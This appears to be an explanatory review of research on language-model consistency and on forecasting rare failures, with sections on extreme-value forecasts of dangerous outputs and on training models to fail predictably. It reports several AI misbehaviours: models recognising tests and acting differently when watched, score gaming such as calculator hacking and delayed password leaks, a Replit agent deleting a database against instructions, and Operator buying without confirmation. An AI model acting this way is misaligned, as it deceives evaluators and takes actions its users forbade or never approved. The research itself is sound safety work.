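Part of the link between accuracy and agreement also comes from how agreement is measured. A model that is right 45% of the time cannot give 24 correct answers to more than 45% of the questions. All 24 answers can match on a larger share of questions only if the model repeats the same wrong answer 24 times on some of them.

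The 92.4% comes largely from differences between datasets, since the nine models had almost the same accuracy on IMDB and much lower accuracy on GPQA. This is good evidence that a given model is more consistent on easy tasks than on hard ones, but weaker evidence that two models with similar accuracy will be equally consistent. OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b are a clear exception. Their accuracy was within about a point on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but the larger model was robust on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%. On MMLU, a 6-point difference in accuracy came with a 40-point difference in robustness.

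Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a similar pattern in the published results of ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables. Across its datasets, robustness and performance had a correlation of 0.91. But on FinQA, one of those datasets, the most robust of the 14 models, Llama 3.1 8B, was also the least accurate. It answered 4% of the questions correctly and had a robustness of 0.63, compared with 0.47 to 0.59 for the others. ToRR bases robustness on how much a model's score varies, so this is another case where a model appears consistent because it nearly always fails.

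The experiments also did not include closed models or agents that use tools. Even on IMDB, where these models answer almost every question correctly, between 6% and 19% of the questions got a different answer in at least one version. Higher accuracy greatly reduced inconsistency in this study, but some remained even at 97% accuracy.

### Small and medium models

In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) repeated identical questions instead of changing them. They tested 26 open models, most with 2 to 8 billion parameters and three with 50 to 80 billion. Each model answered every question ten times at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. The researchers counted a model's answers to a question as consistent if at least nine of the ten were the same.

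This standard is looser than it may appear. A model that gives its most common answer 90% of the time would meet it on 74% of such questions.

The small models typically answered between 50% and 85% of the questions consistently. The three larger ones answered at least 96% consistently at the lowest temperature. The table shows the results for four of the models on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU.

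| Model | Average accuracy at 0.3 | Consistent at temperature 0.3 | Consistent at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 59.0% | 53% | 11% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 64.5% | 79% | 50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 98% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-instruct | 82.6% | 96% | 87% |

Temperature made much less difference to the large models, probably because they gave one answer a far higher probability than the others. But size was not the only influence on consistency. Llama-3-8B-instruct, which was trained further to follow instructions, was much more consistent than Llama-3-8B, although it is the same size and only a little more accurate. Another small model, medllama3-v20, was trained on medical data and answered 96% of a set of medical exam questions consistently.

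Many of these consistent answers were wrong. Llama-3.3-70B gave the same wrong answer at least nine times out of ten on 18% of the MMLU-Redux questions at the lowest temperature, compared with 10% for Llama-3-8B. BioMistral-7B, another medical model, did so on 49% of the medical questions. The larger Llama model is still clearly better for a user because it was right far more often, but asking it the same question again is less likely to reveal a mistake.

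The study included only three larger models, too few to establish how consistency depends on size. Pinhanez and colleagues also warn that larger models may have seen the questions during training, so some of their consistency could come from memorized answers.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI models, as they become more capable, are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by making erratic mistakes. They were concerned with safety, and the two kinds of failure pose different dangers. They compare the erratic mistakes to industrial accidents.

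They divided a model's error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistakes every time, and 1 if all of its error comes from scatter around the right answer.

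The calculation is simplest for SWE-bench, where agents fix faults in software and automatic tests check the result. Suppose a model's code passes a particular test with probability p. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Therefore

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

For a single test, error-incoherence is the success rate. Over many tests, it is the average success rate, with more weight on tests the model fails more often. Model A's error-incoherence is 0, because it fails only on items it never solves, and Model B's is 90%. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a measure based on the probability of each option, but say that a version based on squared errors gave similar results.

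The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. The tasks included GPQA, MMLU, SWE-bench and questions about how an AI would behave in safety-relevant situations. They collected at least 30 responses to each question. For GPQA and MMLU they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance on those benchmarks comes from sensitivity to the prompt.

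The strongest result is from Hägele and colleagues, who grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them and found higher error-incoherence in the groups with longer reasoning. The questions in those groups were also harder. Compared with their mistakes on easy questions, the models' mistakes on hard questions came more from questions they sometimes got right and less from questions they consistently got wrong.

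To separate length from difficulty, the researchers compared responses to the same question. Responses longer than the median for that question had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although their accuracy was about the same. Difficulty alone cannot explain this difference. But longer reasoning may not be the cause, since a model that gets confused early in a run may both reason for longer and give a less predictable answer.

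By contrast, a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This is compatible with Humanity's First Exam, where higher reasoning effort usually made models more consistent.

The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their error-incoherence fell on easy MMLU questions. It stayed level or rose on the hardest questions, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 did not. The larger Qwen3 models still made fewer errors on the hardest questions, but their variance fell more slowly than their bias.

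In a simpler experiment with a clearer result, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that these models learned the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably.

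Averaging several answers reduced variance without affecting bias. With o4-mini on GPQA, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, so averaging ten left about a tenth of it. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impossible for agents, which cannot undo an action and try again.

### Disputes over what incoherence means

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper's technical definition of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning, which is acting without a stable purpose. Under the paper's definition, a model that solves a problem 99% of the time and makes an unrelated slip in the other 1% is almost entirely incoherent in its errors. RobertM also argues that the experiments could not have justified conclusions about future alignment problems, whatever their results.

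The criticism of the word "incoherence" is fair. *The Hot Mess of AI* used it in the conference abstract, but the current text uses the narrower "error-incoherence". Bias, the other half of the comparison, has a similar problem. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has high bias, most likely because it doesn't know the chemistry. Bias on such questions is poor evidence about whether a model would pursue a harmful goal.

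*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment, which groups questions by reasoning length, is not enough to establish the paper's conclusion. The comparison of long and short responses to the same question partly answers this objection because it holds difficulty fixed, but it cannot show that longer reasoning causes the scatter. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic finding but argues that error-incoherence combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

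Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied to critics that simple definitions and measured trends are among the best available predictors of how very capable systems will behave, and better than thought experiments. One critic imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error would come from variance, but this did not reassure the critic that the model wouldn't pursue goals against human interests. Sohl-Dickstein answered that having such a model would still be a much better position to be in.

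That answer is reasonable if the numbers hold in the situations that matter. In that case, the model is reassuring because its bias is tiny, not because bias is a small share of its error. A model with a bias of 0.5 and a very large variance could have the same error-incoherence and be far more dangerous.

### The amount of inconsistency and its share of the errors

A reader commenting on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* asks how agents could be getting more incoherent when companies are competing to build agents that stay coherent for longer. Both can happen because the amount of inconsistency can fall while its share of the remaining errors rises. The table shows this for a model with the same success rate on every item.

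| Success rate | Error | Variance | Error-incoherence | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0099 | 99% | 0.96 |

As the model's success rate rises from 90% to 99%, it becomes much more consistent. Its variance falls by almost nine tenths, and its outcome consistency rises from 0.64 to 0.96. Its error-incoherence also rises, from 90% to 99%, because nearly all of the few remaining errors are ones the model would usually avoid.

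The two quantities can still move in opposite directions when success rates vary from item to item, as they do for real models. Suppose a small model attempts 100 hard items, always fails 40 and solves the other 60 half the time. A larger model always fails 10, solves 40 half the time and always solves 50.

| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 70% | 30% |
| Items with varying results | 60 | 40 |
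| Average variance | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Error-incoherence | 21% | 33% |

The larger model's results vary on fewer items, so a user would find it more consistent. But a researcher who looked only at its errors would find them less consistent, because most of the errors that the smaller model repeated are gone. The Qwen3 results on the hardest questions resemble this example.

Error-incoherence does not have to rise with capability. At the lowest temperature, Llama-3-8B's most frequent answer was wrong on 39% of the MMLU-Redux questions, and its answers varied on about three quarters of those. Llama-3.3-70B's most frequent answer was wrong on 19%, and its answers varied on only about one in twenty of those. The larger model was more consistent both overall and in its errors. This agrees with what Hägele and colleagues found for easy questions. In Humanity's First Exam, too, the most accurate model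 had the smallest reliability gap, and most of its few failures were on prompts it almost never solved.

The studies also disagree partly because they measure different things. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues and Pinhanez and colleagues check whether a model repeats its answer, so a weak model that guesses is rated inconsistent. Rabanser and colleagues check whether an agent repeats its success or failure, so a weak agent that fails in a different way each time is rated consistent. Moving from a weak model to a moderately capable one can therefore improve the first measure and worsen the second.

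Much of the remaining difference between benchmarks comes from their difficulty. When a model improves, it becomes more consistent on items it used to solve occasionally and now always solves, but less consistent on items it could never solve and now solves occasionally. IMDB has almost no items of the second kind left. A hard agent benchmark may have many, so a more capable agent can vary as much as its predecessor while completing far more tasks.

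A model's accuracy on a task is thus a good first guide to its consistency on that task, especially near 100%. Accuracy is a poor guide in the middle of the range, and the two gpt-oss models show that it can mislead even at 94%. A company that switches to a more accurate model can expect fewer inconsistent results on its existing work if the old model already did most of that work correctly. If the company then gives the new model harder work, it may see as much inconsistency as before.

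## Whether a finite test can forecast the worst case

A company may test a model on 1,000 queries and then use it to answer a billion. Even if no test query fails, the 3/n bound allows up to three million failures in use. But the bound only counts failures, and some queries come much closer to causing harm than others. One query might produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 runs, and another once in a trillion. To forecast the worst case, researchers measure how close each test query comes to causing a failure, then use the riskiest ones to estimate the risk of the worst query in a billion.

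### How the largest value grows with the sample

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest and smallest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate a century's highest flood from a few decades of river levels.

Let S(x) be the share of a population with values above x. In n independent draws, the chance that no value is above x is (1 − S(x))ⁿ, which is close to e^(−n × S(x)) when n is large. Suppose the upper end of the population falls off exponentially, with S(x) = e^(−x). Setting x to ln n + z gives

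P(largest value ≤ ln n + z) ≈ e^(−e^(−z))

The right-hand side does not contain n, so a larger sample moves the distribution of the maximum upward by ln n but leaves its shape the same. This shape is called the Gumbel distribution.

The distribution of maxima from other populations can settle into other shapes. The largest of 10,000 values is also the largest of 100 group maxima, each taken from 100 values. If the distribution of group maxima no longer changes shape as the groups grow, the largest of several group maxima must have the same distribution, apart from a shift or a stretch. Only three families of distributions have this property, so the settled shape must belong to one of them.

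| Limiting shape | Upper end of the population | Typical effect of ten times as many values |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | Falls off roughly exponentially | Adds a similar amount to the maximum each time |
| Fréchet | Falls off more slowly, as a power of x | Multiplies the maximum by a constant |
| Weibull | Stops at a fixed limit | Closes a constant share of the distance to the limit |

### Extending a line from the top scores

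With a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of S(x) is close to a straight line for large x:

ln S(x) ≈ ax + b

The slope a is negative. The value that one draw in n exceeds is a natural forecast for the maximum of n draws. Setting S(x) to 1/n gives

forecast = −(ln n + b) / a

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this to AI models. For each query they measured the *elicitation probability* p, the chance that one run produces the unwanted behavior. They converted p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. A probability of one in a million scores −2.63, and 50% scores 0.37. They then fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test.

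In the example below, the riskiest 1% of test queries have a p of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have a p of at least one in 10,000. The line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. The last two columns show the forecasts if the p value for the riskiest 0.1% had been about three times lower or higher.

| Number of queries | Score on the line | Forecast of the highest p | If three times lower | If three times higher |
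|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% | 0.3% | 6.4% |
| 1 million | −1.00 | 6.5% | 1.3% | 20% |
| 1 billion | 0.21 | 45% | 16% | 73% |

The test would probably show no failures if it ran each query once, yet the line predicts that the worst of a billion queries would cause harm almost half the time. If one test value is three times too low, the forecast for 100,000 queries is almost six times lower, and if it is three times too high, the forecast is almost four times higher. Fitting the line to ten scores instead of two makes it steadier, but it still depends on very few queries.

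The forecast is reliable only if test queries and real queries come from the same population, the line stays straight far beyond the range of the test, and the test includes the kinds of query that will score highest in real use.

### Forecasts of dangerous answers

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether Claude models would reveal how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned to help with any request wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. In most experiments, p was the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. This probability takes a single calculation, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

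The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the test scores and used it to predict the maximum. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the top scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
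| Highest p of any query | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.29 | 2.52 |

An error of 1.67 means a forecast was off by a factor of 47, and an error of 2.37 means a factor of 235. The line was clearly better, but its forecasts were still rough. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of them were within a factor of ten. If that percentage covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these misses averaged less than two percentage points.

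The direction of the errors matters for safety because an underestimate could lead a company to release a dangerous model. The line underestimated the highest p in 34% of cases, and the bell curve did so in 72%. The line's average error fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real harm. The researchers ran each of 10,000 queries at least 100 times on Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether the answers contained a key term for making the substance. Their forecasts of the highest p had an average error of only 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. In 75% of cases, they also correctly predicted whether any query would have a p above 50%. But the experiment took at least a million runs for each substance.

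They also tested models that had not been asked for anything dangerous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under as many as 100,000 different hidden instructions. Forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points using the line and 12 using the bell curve. When no instruction in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a company most needs a forecast, the errors were 14 points for the line and 18 for the bell curve.

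The case for a Gumbel tail rests partly on an analogy. During training, a model's average error falls as a power of the computation used. Jones and colleagues suggest that searching more queries for the riskiest one resembles further training, so −ln p for that query should also fall as a power of the number of queries. In the worked example, it falls by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The theory equally allows the other two shapes, and the researchers propose checking which one fits.

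No forecast covered more than about 1,000 times as many queries as the test, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires forecasting for a million times as many. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue, but nobody has checked it at that scale. Angell and colleagues successfully forecast risks for 70% of their reworded requests from the other 30%, which is a much smaller extrapolation.

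### Working toward the tail in stages

Eshra and colleagues estimated the probability of extremely long answers from Claude and GPT-5.4 by using successive groups of prompts, each of which had to pass a higher threshold than the last. They multiplied the shares that passed to get the estimate, rather than extrapolating from a fitted line.

The software defines each prompt by 200 random numbers, which it converts into 40 tokens. It varies the prompts that passed by making small changes to their numbers, which gives related prompts. A rule for accepting changes keeps the prompts in the same proportions as in the original population.

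They applied the method to ten open models. With the same rules for generating prompts, the estimated probability of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. They also estimated how often models repeated the same phrases almost endlessly. The lowest of these estimates, about one in 2,400 for Qwen3-14B, took 3,700 runs.

Eshra and colleagues compared the average of five estimates with plain sampling in four cases, and all four averages were within plain sampling's margin of error. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in that comparison. The first stage takes 1,000 runs and each later one takes 900, so an event with a probability of one in a billion would need nine stages but only about 8,200 runs. However, the study used at most four stages, and an error at any stage carries over to the final estimate.

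The results also show that extrapolating a trend can badly underestimate the length of the longest answers. When OLMo-3-7B was given prompts built from its own vocabulary, 10% of its answers had at least 479 tokens and 1% had at least 992. If length continued to double with each tenfold drop in frequency, 0.4% of answers would have at least about 1,300 tokens. The staged estimate was that 0.4% reached 20,000.

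Repetition probably explains the jump. OLMo-3-7B repeated itself almost endlessly on about 0.7% of the same kind of prompts. A model stuck in a loop continues until the software stops it, rather than writing a slightly longer answer than usual, and the lengths of ordinary answers can't be used to predict this.

### Several kinds of failure

The forecast can be far too low if the test misses a kind of failure altogether. In the example with 1,000 test queries, suppose one query in 20,000 uses an unusual trick that makes the model give a harmful answer half the time. The test has a 95% chance of containing no such queries, while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about five. The line would still predict a highest p of 1.7%, but the true figure would be about 50%.

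Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, divide the error of the forecast into parts:

forecast − actual maximum ≈ noise + curvature − effect of missing kinds

The noise comes from the random selection of queries, and with ten scores it tends to make the forecast too high. Curvature can push the forecast either way. For example, maxima from a bell curve approach the Gumbel shape only slowly, which makes the forecast too high. One value in 100 exceeds 2.33 standard deviations and one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09. A straight line through these points, with rarity on a log scale, predicts 7.7 for one in a billion, but the true value is 6.0. A tail that falls off more slowly than an exponential makes the forecast too low, and omitting a kind of risky query always does.

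Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's answer began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by factors ranging from 5 for the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to 246 for the 27-billion version, with no consistent trend by size. Each factor is the typical error at the deployment size where that model's forecast did worst. Each test used only 44 prompts, so larger tests should give better forecasts.

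The queries may explain why these results differ from the Claude results, where most forecasts were too high. Jones and colleagues generated all their queries about a substance from one instruction, so those queries were probably fairly alike. WildChat's prompts come from many users with different purposes, which makes them more like a company's real traffic.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varied the details of school mathematics problems and found that, even on these simple tasks, a small set of inputs caused failures at far higher rates than the rest. It proposes directing more runs toward inputs like those that have already failed. This method needs fewer runs to measure known kinds of failure, but it can't be applied to a kind of failure until the search has found it.

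Some tails make the forecast too high instead. When Schwarzer and Niekum scored WildChat conversations by properties such as answer length and toxicity, the highest scores seemed to level off near an upper limit, but the straight-line forecast continued past it.

### More test items cannot replace more runs

A related problem is forecasting what happens over repeated attempts at the same task, such as when a user asks for harmful instructions 1,000 times. Running each item once cannot distinguish Model A, which always succeeds on 90% of items and always fails on the rest, from Model B, which has a 90% chance of succeeding on every item. Both succeed 90% of the time, however many items there are. Running each item twice can distinguish them, because A succeeds both times on 90% of items and B on 81%.

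Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that a similar ambiguity remains for any number of runs. If a tester makes n runs per item and k is greater than n, two populations of items can produce identical test results but have different values of pass@k. Testing more items makes the results more precise but cannot show which population the items came from.

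The ambiguity can be large in practice. Singh and Singh used published data with 10,000 runs of Llama-3-70B on each of 128 mathematics problems. They calculated that with 16 runs per problem, even a tester with an unlimited supply of such problems could only place the share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts between 0.003% and 7.6%. The full data gave 3.1%. With 64 runs per problem, the range narrowed to between 3.08% and 3.19%.

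A forecaster can get a single answer by assuming a shape for the distribution of success rates. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two adjustable settings, and give more runs to the hardest problems. With 10,000 runs in total, their forecasts of pass@k were much closer to the truth than those from two earlier methods, one that extended a straight line and one that fitted a beta distribution more crudely.

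Kazdan and colleagues explain why a straight-line forecast can mislead. The failure rate may be the sum of a large part that shrinks quickly with more attempts and a small part that shrinks slowly. A short test mainly shows the large part, but the small part determines the result after thousands of attempts.

The beta distribution can fail for the same reason. Singh and Singh fitted one to Llama-3-70B's results on 127 school mathematics problems. The model's success rate was 0.13% on one problem and above 20% on all the others. The fitted curve underestimated the expected share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts by a factor of about 200, because it could not represent a single very hard problem among many easy ones. On three other sets of results, the same type of fit overestimated this share by only 6% to 43%.

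### Training a model to fail predictably

No forecasting method can recover information that the test doesn't contain, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment. They use the small set to forecast the highest risks in the large one, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

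A model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment without safeguards, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore allows only adjustments aimed at lowering a prompt's risk.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried this on a game in which a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, must keep a password secret from users who try to extract it. Their training reduced the forecast's squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, or the typical error by a factor of about eight. Training the model only to leak less reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. Both methods made the worst leak about 10⁴⁰ times less likely. At probabilities that low, a company gains little from a more accurate forecast, because it only needs to know that leaks will practically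 never happen.

The method was less successful elsewhere. In a simulated maze with rare traps, it improved the forecast about as much as ordinary training for better performance did. In the first trials on toxic WildChat prompts, the trained models stopped giving usable replies and mostly wrote asterisks. A version that keeps the model close to its original behavior avoided this and reduced the squared error on those prompts by a factor of 3.2, or the typical error by a factor of about 1.8.

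Training also requires risk scores for sets of prompts as large as the simulated deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the training to be most useful when a company needs many forecasts for new but similar tasks. They warn that a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, such as by leaking the password later in its answer. In a check of 8,064 longer answers from each model, the original 4-billion-parameter model leaked the password 388 times and the trained model never did.

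### Use that differs from the test

Tests and real use can look almost identical overall and still differ greatly in their worst cases. If one real query in a million is of a dangerous kind missing from the tests, almost any overall comparison will show no difference. In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the others. The squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Training on the same mismatch reduced it by a factor of about 59, but this required examples of the stronger attacks.

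Williams and colleagues used simulated deployments at OpenAI to forecast behavior rates for three GPT-5-series models, then compared the forecasts with the rates after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. Without those differences, changes in what users asked would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold. These forecasts cover average rates of known behaviors, which are easier to predict than the worst case.

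The worst case is harder to forecast when users search for failures, because they do not choose queries at random. In a search by Eshra and colleagues, OLMo-3-7B's median answer grew from 69 tokens in the first stage to 4,159 among the new prompts in the third, after 2,800 runs in total. Someone who searched the same way would soon get very long answers routinely, though random prompts rarely produce them. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers, and Kazdan and colleagues also exclude attackers who learn from earlier attempts.

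Jones and colleagues propose building tests from past queries or from a small trial release, and continuing to measure the highest elicitation probability after launch. A company could then update its forecast as use changes and intervene when the risk approaches a limit. This would help with gradual changes but would give little warning of a new attack that works on the first try.

### Models that recognize a test

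All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way during a test as in use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model that recognizes a test might behave better because it is being watched, or worse because it infers that actions in a simulation have no consequences. Extrapolating from the test scores cannot correct for this, because every score would come from the altered behavior.

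*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones better than chance, using the internal activity of each of six models. This doesn't show that the models acted on the difference. But the paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

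Williams and colleagues found that when a test consisted of real conversations, GPT-5-series models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as they did in actual use, and far less often than in traditional tests. However, ordinary conversations rarely include situations where a model could do the most damage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that models are probably not yet used for many high-stakes tasks of this kind. A model could therefore reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, however realistic the rest of the setting.

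## What consistency deployment requires

A company usually needs to know only whether a model's failure rate is high enough to change the company's decision, not the exact rate. Suppose an agent issues refunds, a wrong refund costs $200 on average, and a person can check a refund for $1 and catch every error. Checking pays for itself if more than one refund in 200, or 0.5%, is wrong, so it is worthwhile whether the true rate is 2% or 5%. If 600 refunds typical of real ones include no errors, the 3/n bound on the error rate is 0.5%, and the company can reasonably stop checking.

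The ceiling and the floor instead help the company decide what to do about the failures. If the ceiling is high and the floor is low, the model can do the task, so retries or votes may be enough. If the ceiling is low, the company should give the task to a person or to another model.

### Failure targets in engineering

When a failure could kill people, engineers set the acceptable failure rate in advance. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function needed no more than once a year, such as shutting a valve after a gas leak, each level limits the probability that the function fails when needed. For functions in more frequent or continuous use, each level limits the hourly rate of dangerous failures.

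| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

A SIL 4 valve must therefore fail less than once in 10,000 leaks. Rabanser and colleagues give the limit as one in 100,000, but that is the strict end of the SIL 4 range.

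For large passenger aircraft, US rules require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which the Federal Aviation Administration interprets as about one in a billion per flight hour. European guidance on the equivalent rule describes how regulators reached that number. They started from roughly one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours, to the aircraft's own systems. They assumed that about 100 different system failures could each be catastrophic, and divided the one in ten million among them. This gives a limit of one in a billion for each type of catastrophic failure and a total of one in ten million for the aircraft.

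These targets apply to what a whole system does, because the reliability of one part is a poor guide to the result. Shutting off a leaking gas pipe takes a detector, a controller and a valve. If each fails one time in 2,000, each would meet SIL 3 on its own, but the three together fail about three times in 2,000 and meet only SIL 2.

Extra parts can also make a system much safer than any of its components. Two valves in a row that each fail 1% of the time would both fail once in 10,000 times if their failures were independent. But if one failure in 20 has a cause that affects both valves, such as a bad batch of seals, both fail about six times as often. US aviation rules forbid designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

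Engineers apply the numerical targets to random hardware failures. They control design faults, including all software faults, mainly through requirements on how a product is developed, reviewed and tested, because testing alone could not demonstrate such low rates. By the 3/n rule, supporting a claim of one failure per billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one machine. A language model's errors are like software faults on items it always fails, and like random hardware failures on items it fails only sometimes.

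A company can use the same reasoning to work out what it needs from a model. Suppose it will accept one wrong payment in ten million. A model prepares the payments, and a separate program blocks any payment to an account not on an approved list. If the program stops 99.9% of the wrong payments, the model can get one payment in 10,000 wrong. Showing that the model meets this rate takes 30,000 runs without a failure, compared with 30 million if the model worked alone. To show that the program stops 99.9% of wrong payments, the company would also have to test it on about 3,000 of them and find that it blocks every one.

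Those wrong payments must resemble the ones the model actually makes. If the model usually errs by paying the wrong approved supplier, the list will stop almost none of its mistakes.

### Long tasks and autonomy

The reliability required at each step rises quickly with the length of a task. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, independently of the others, and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ.

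| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

When failures are rare, the acceptable failure rate per step is roughly the acceptable rate for the whole task divided by the number of steps. An agent that should fail at most 1% of its 100-step tasks can therefore fail at only about 0.01% of steps.

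Real agents may complete more tasks than the table predicts because they can notice and fix mistakes. An agent that repairs nine out of ten of its errors reduces a 1% failure rate per step to 0.1%, and completes 90% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. The completion rate is also higher when some tasks are harder than others. If an agent never fails a step in half of its tasks and fails 2% of steps in the other half, its average success rate is still 99% per step, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks.

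More autonomous agents need to be more consistent because fewer people can catch a mistake before it takes effect. A person who approves every step and stops nine out of ten errors improves the result as much as an agent that repairs nine out of ten itself. Someone who sees only the finished work can reject it but may not be able to reverse what the agent did along the way. Rabanser and colleagues cite two such cases. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation.

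### What retries and voting can repair

The simplest remedy for an unreliable model is to let it try again. If a perfect check picks out a correct answer whenever there is one, the model's success rate over k attempts is its pass@k, but most checks also accept some incorrect answers.

If a model retries until an imperfect check accepts an answer, the accepted answers are least reliable on the items the model rarely or never solves, which is where the company most needs the check. Suppose the check accepts all correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. On an item the model solves 90% of the time, 98% of accepted answers are correct (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2)). That share falls to 36% on an item it solves 10% of the time, and to zero on an item it never solves.

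Voting needs no check. Model B's 97.2% for a majority of three runs on two-choice questions is the chance that all three runs are right plus the chance that exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2%

By the same formula, voting lowers accuracy on items where the model's success rate is below 50%. GPT-5's 70% success rate on the car wash question would rise to 78% with three votes, but a success rate of 30% would fall to 22%. For a model tested on one item of each kind, voting would make the answers to both more consistent but leave average accuracy at 50%.

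Voting can help a lot over a long task if the model is usually right at every step. Three votes per step raise a success rate of 99% per step to 99.97%, which raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 97%. This triples the number of runs, and the vote has to happen before the agent acts. The gain also depends on errors at each step being independent between runs. Voting doesn't help if the 1% consists of steps that the model always gets wrong.

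### Adding other models

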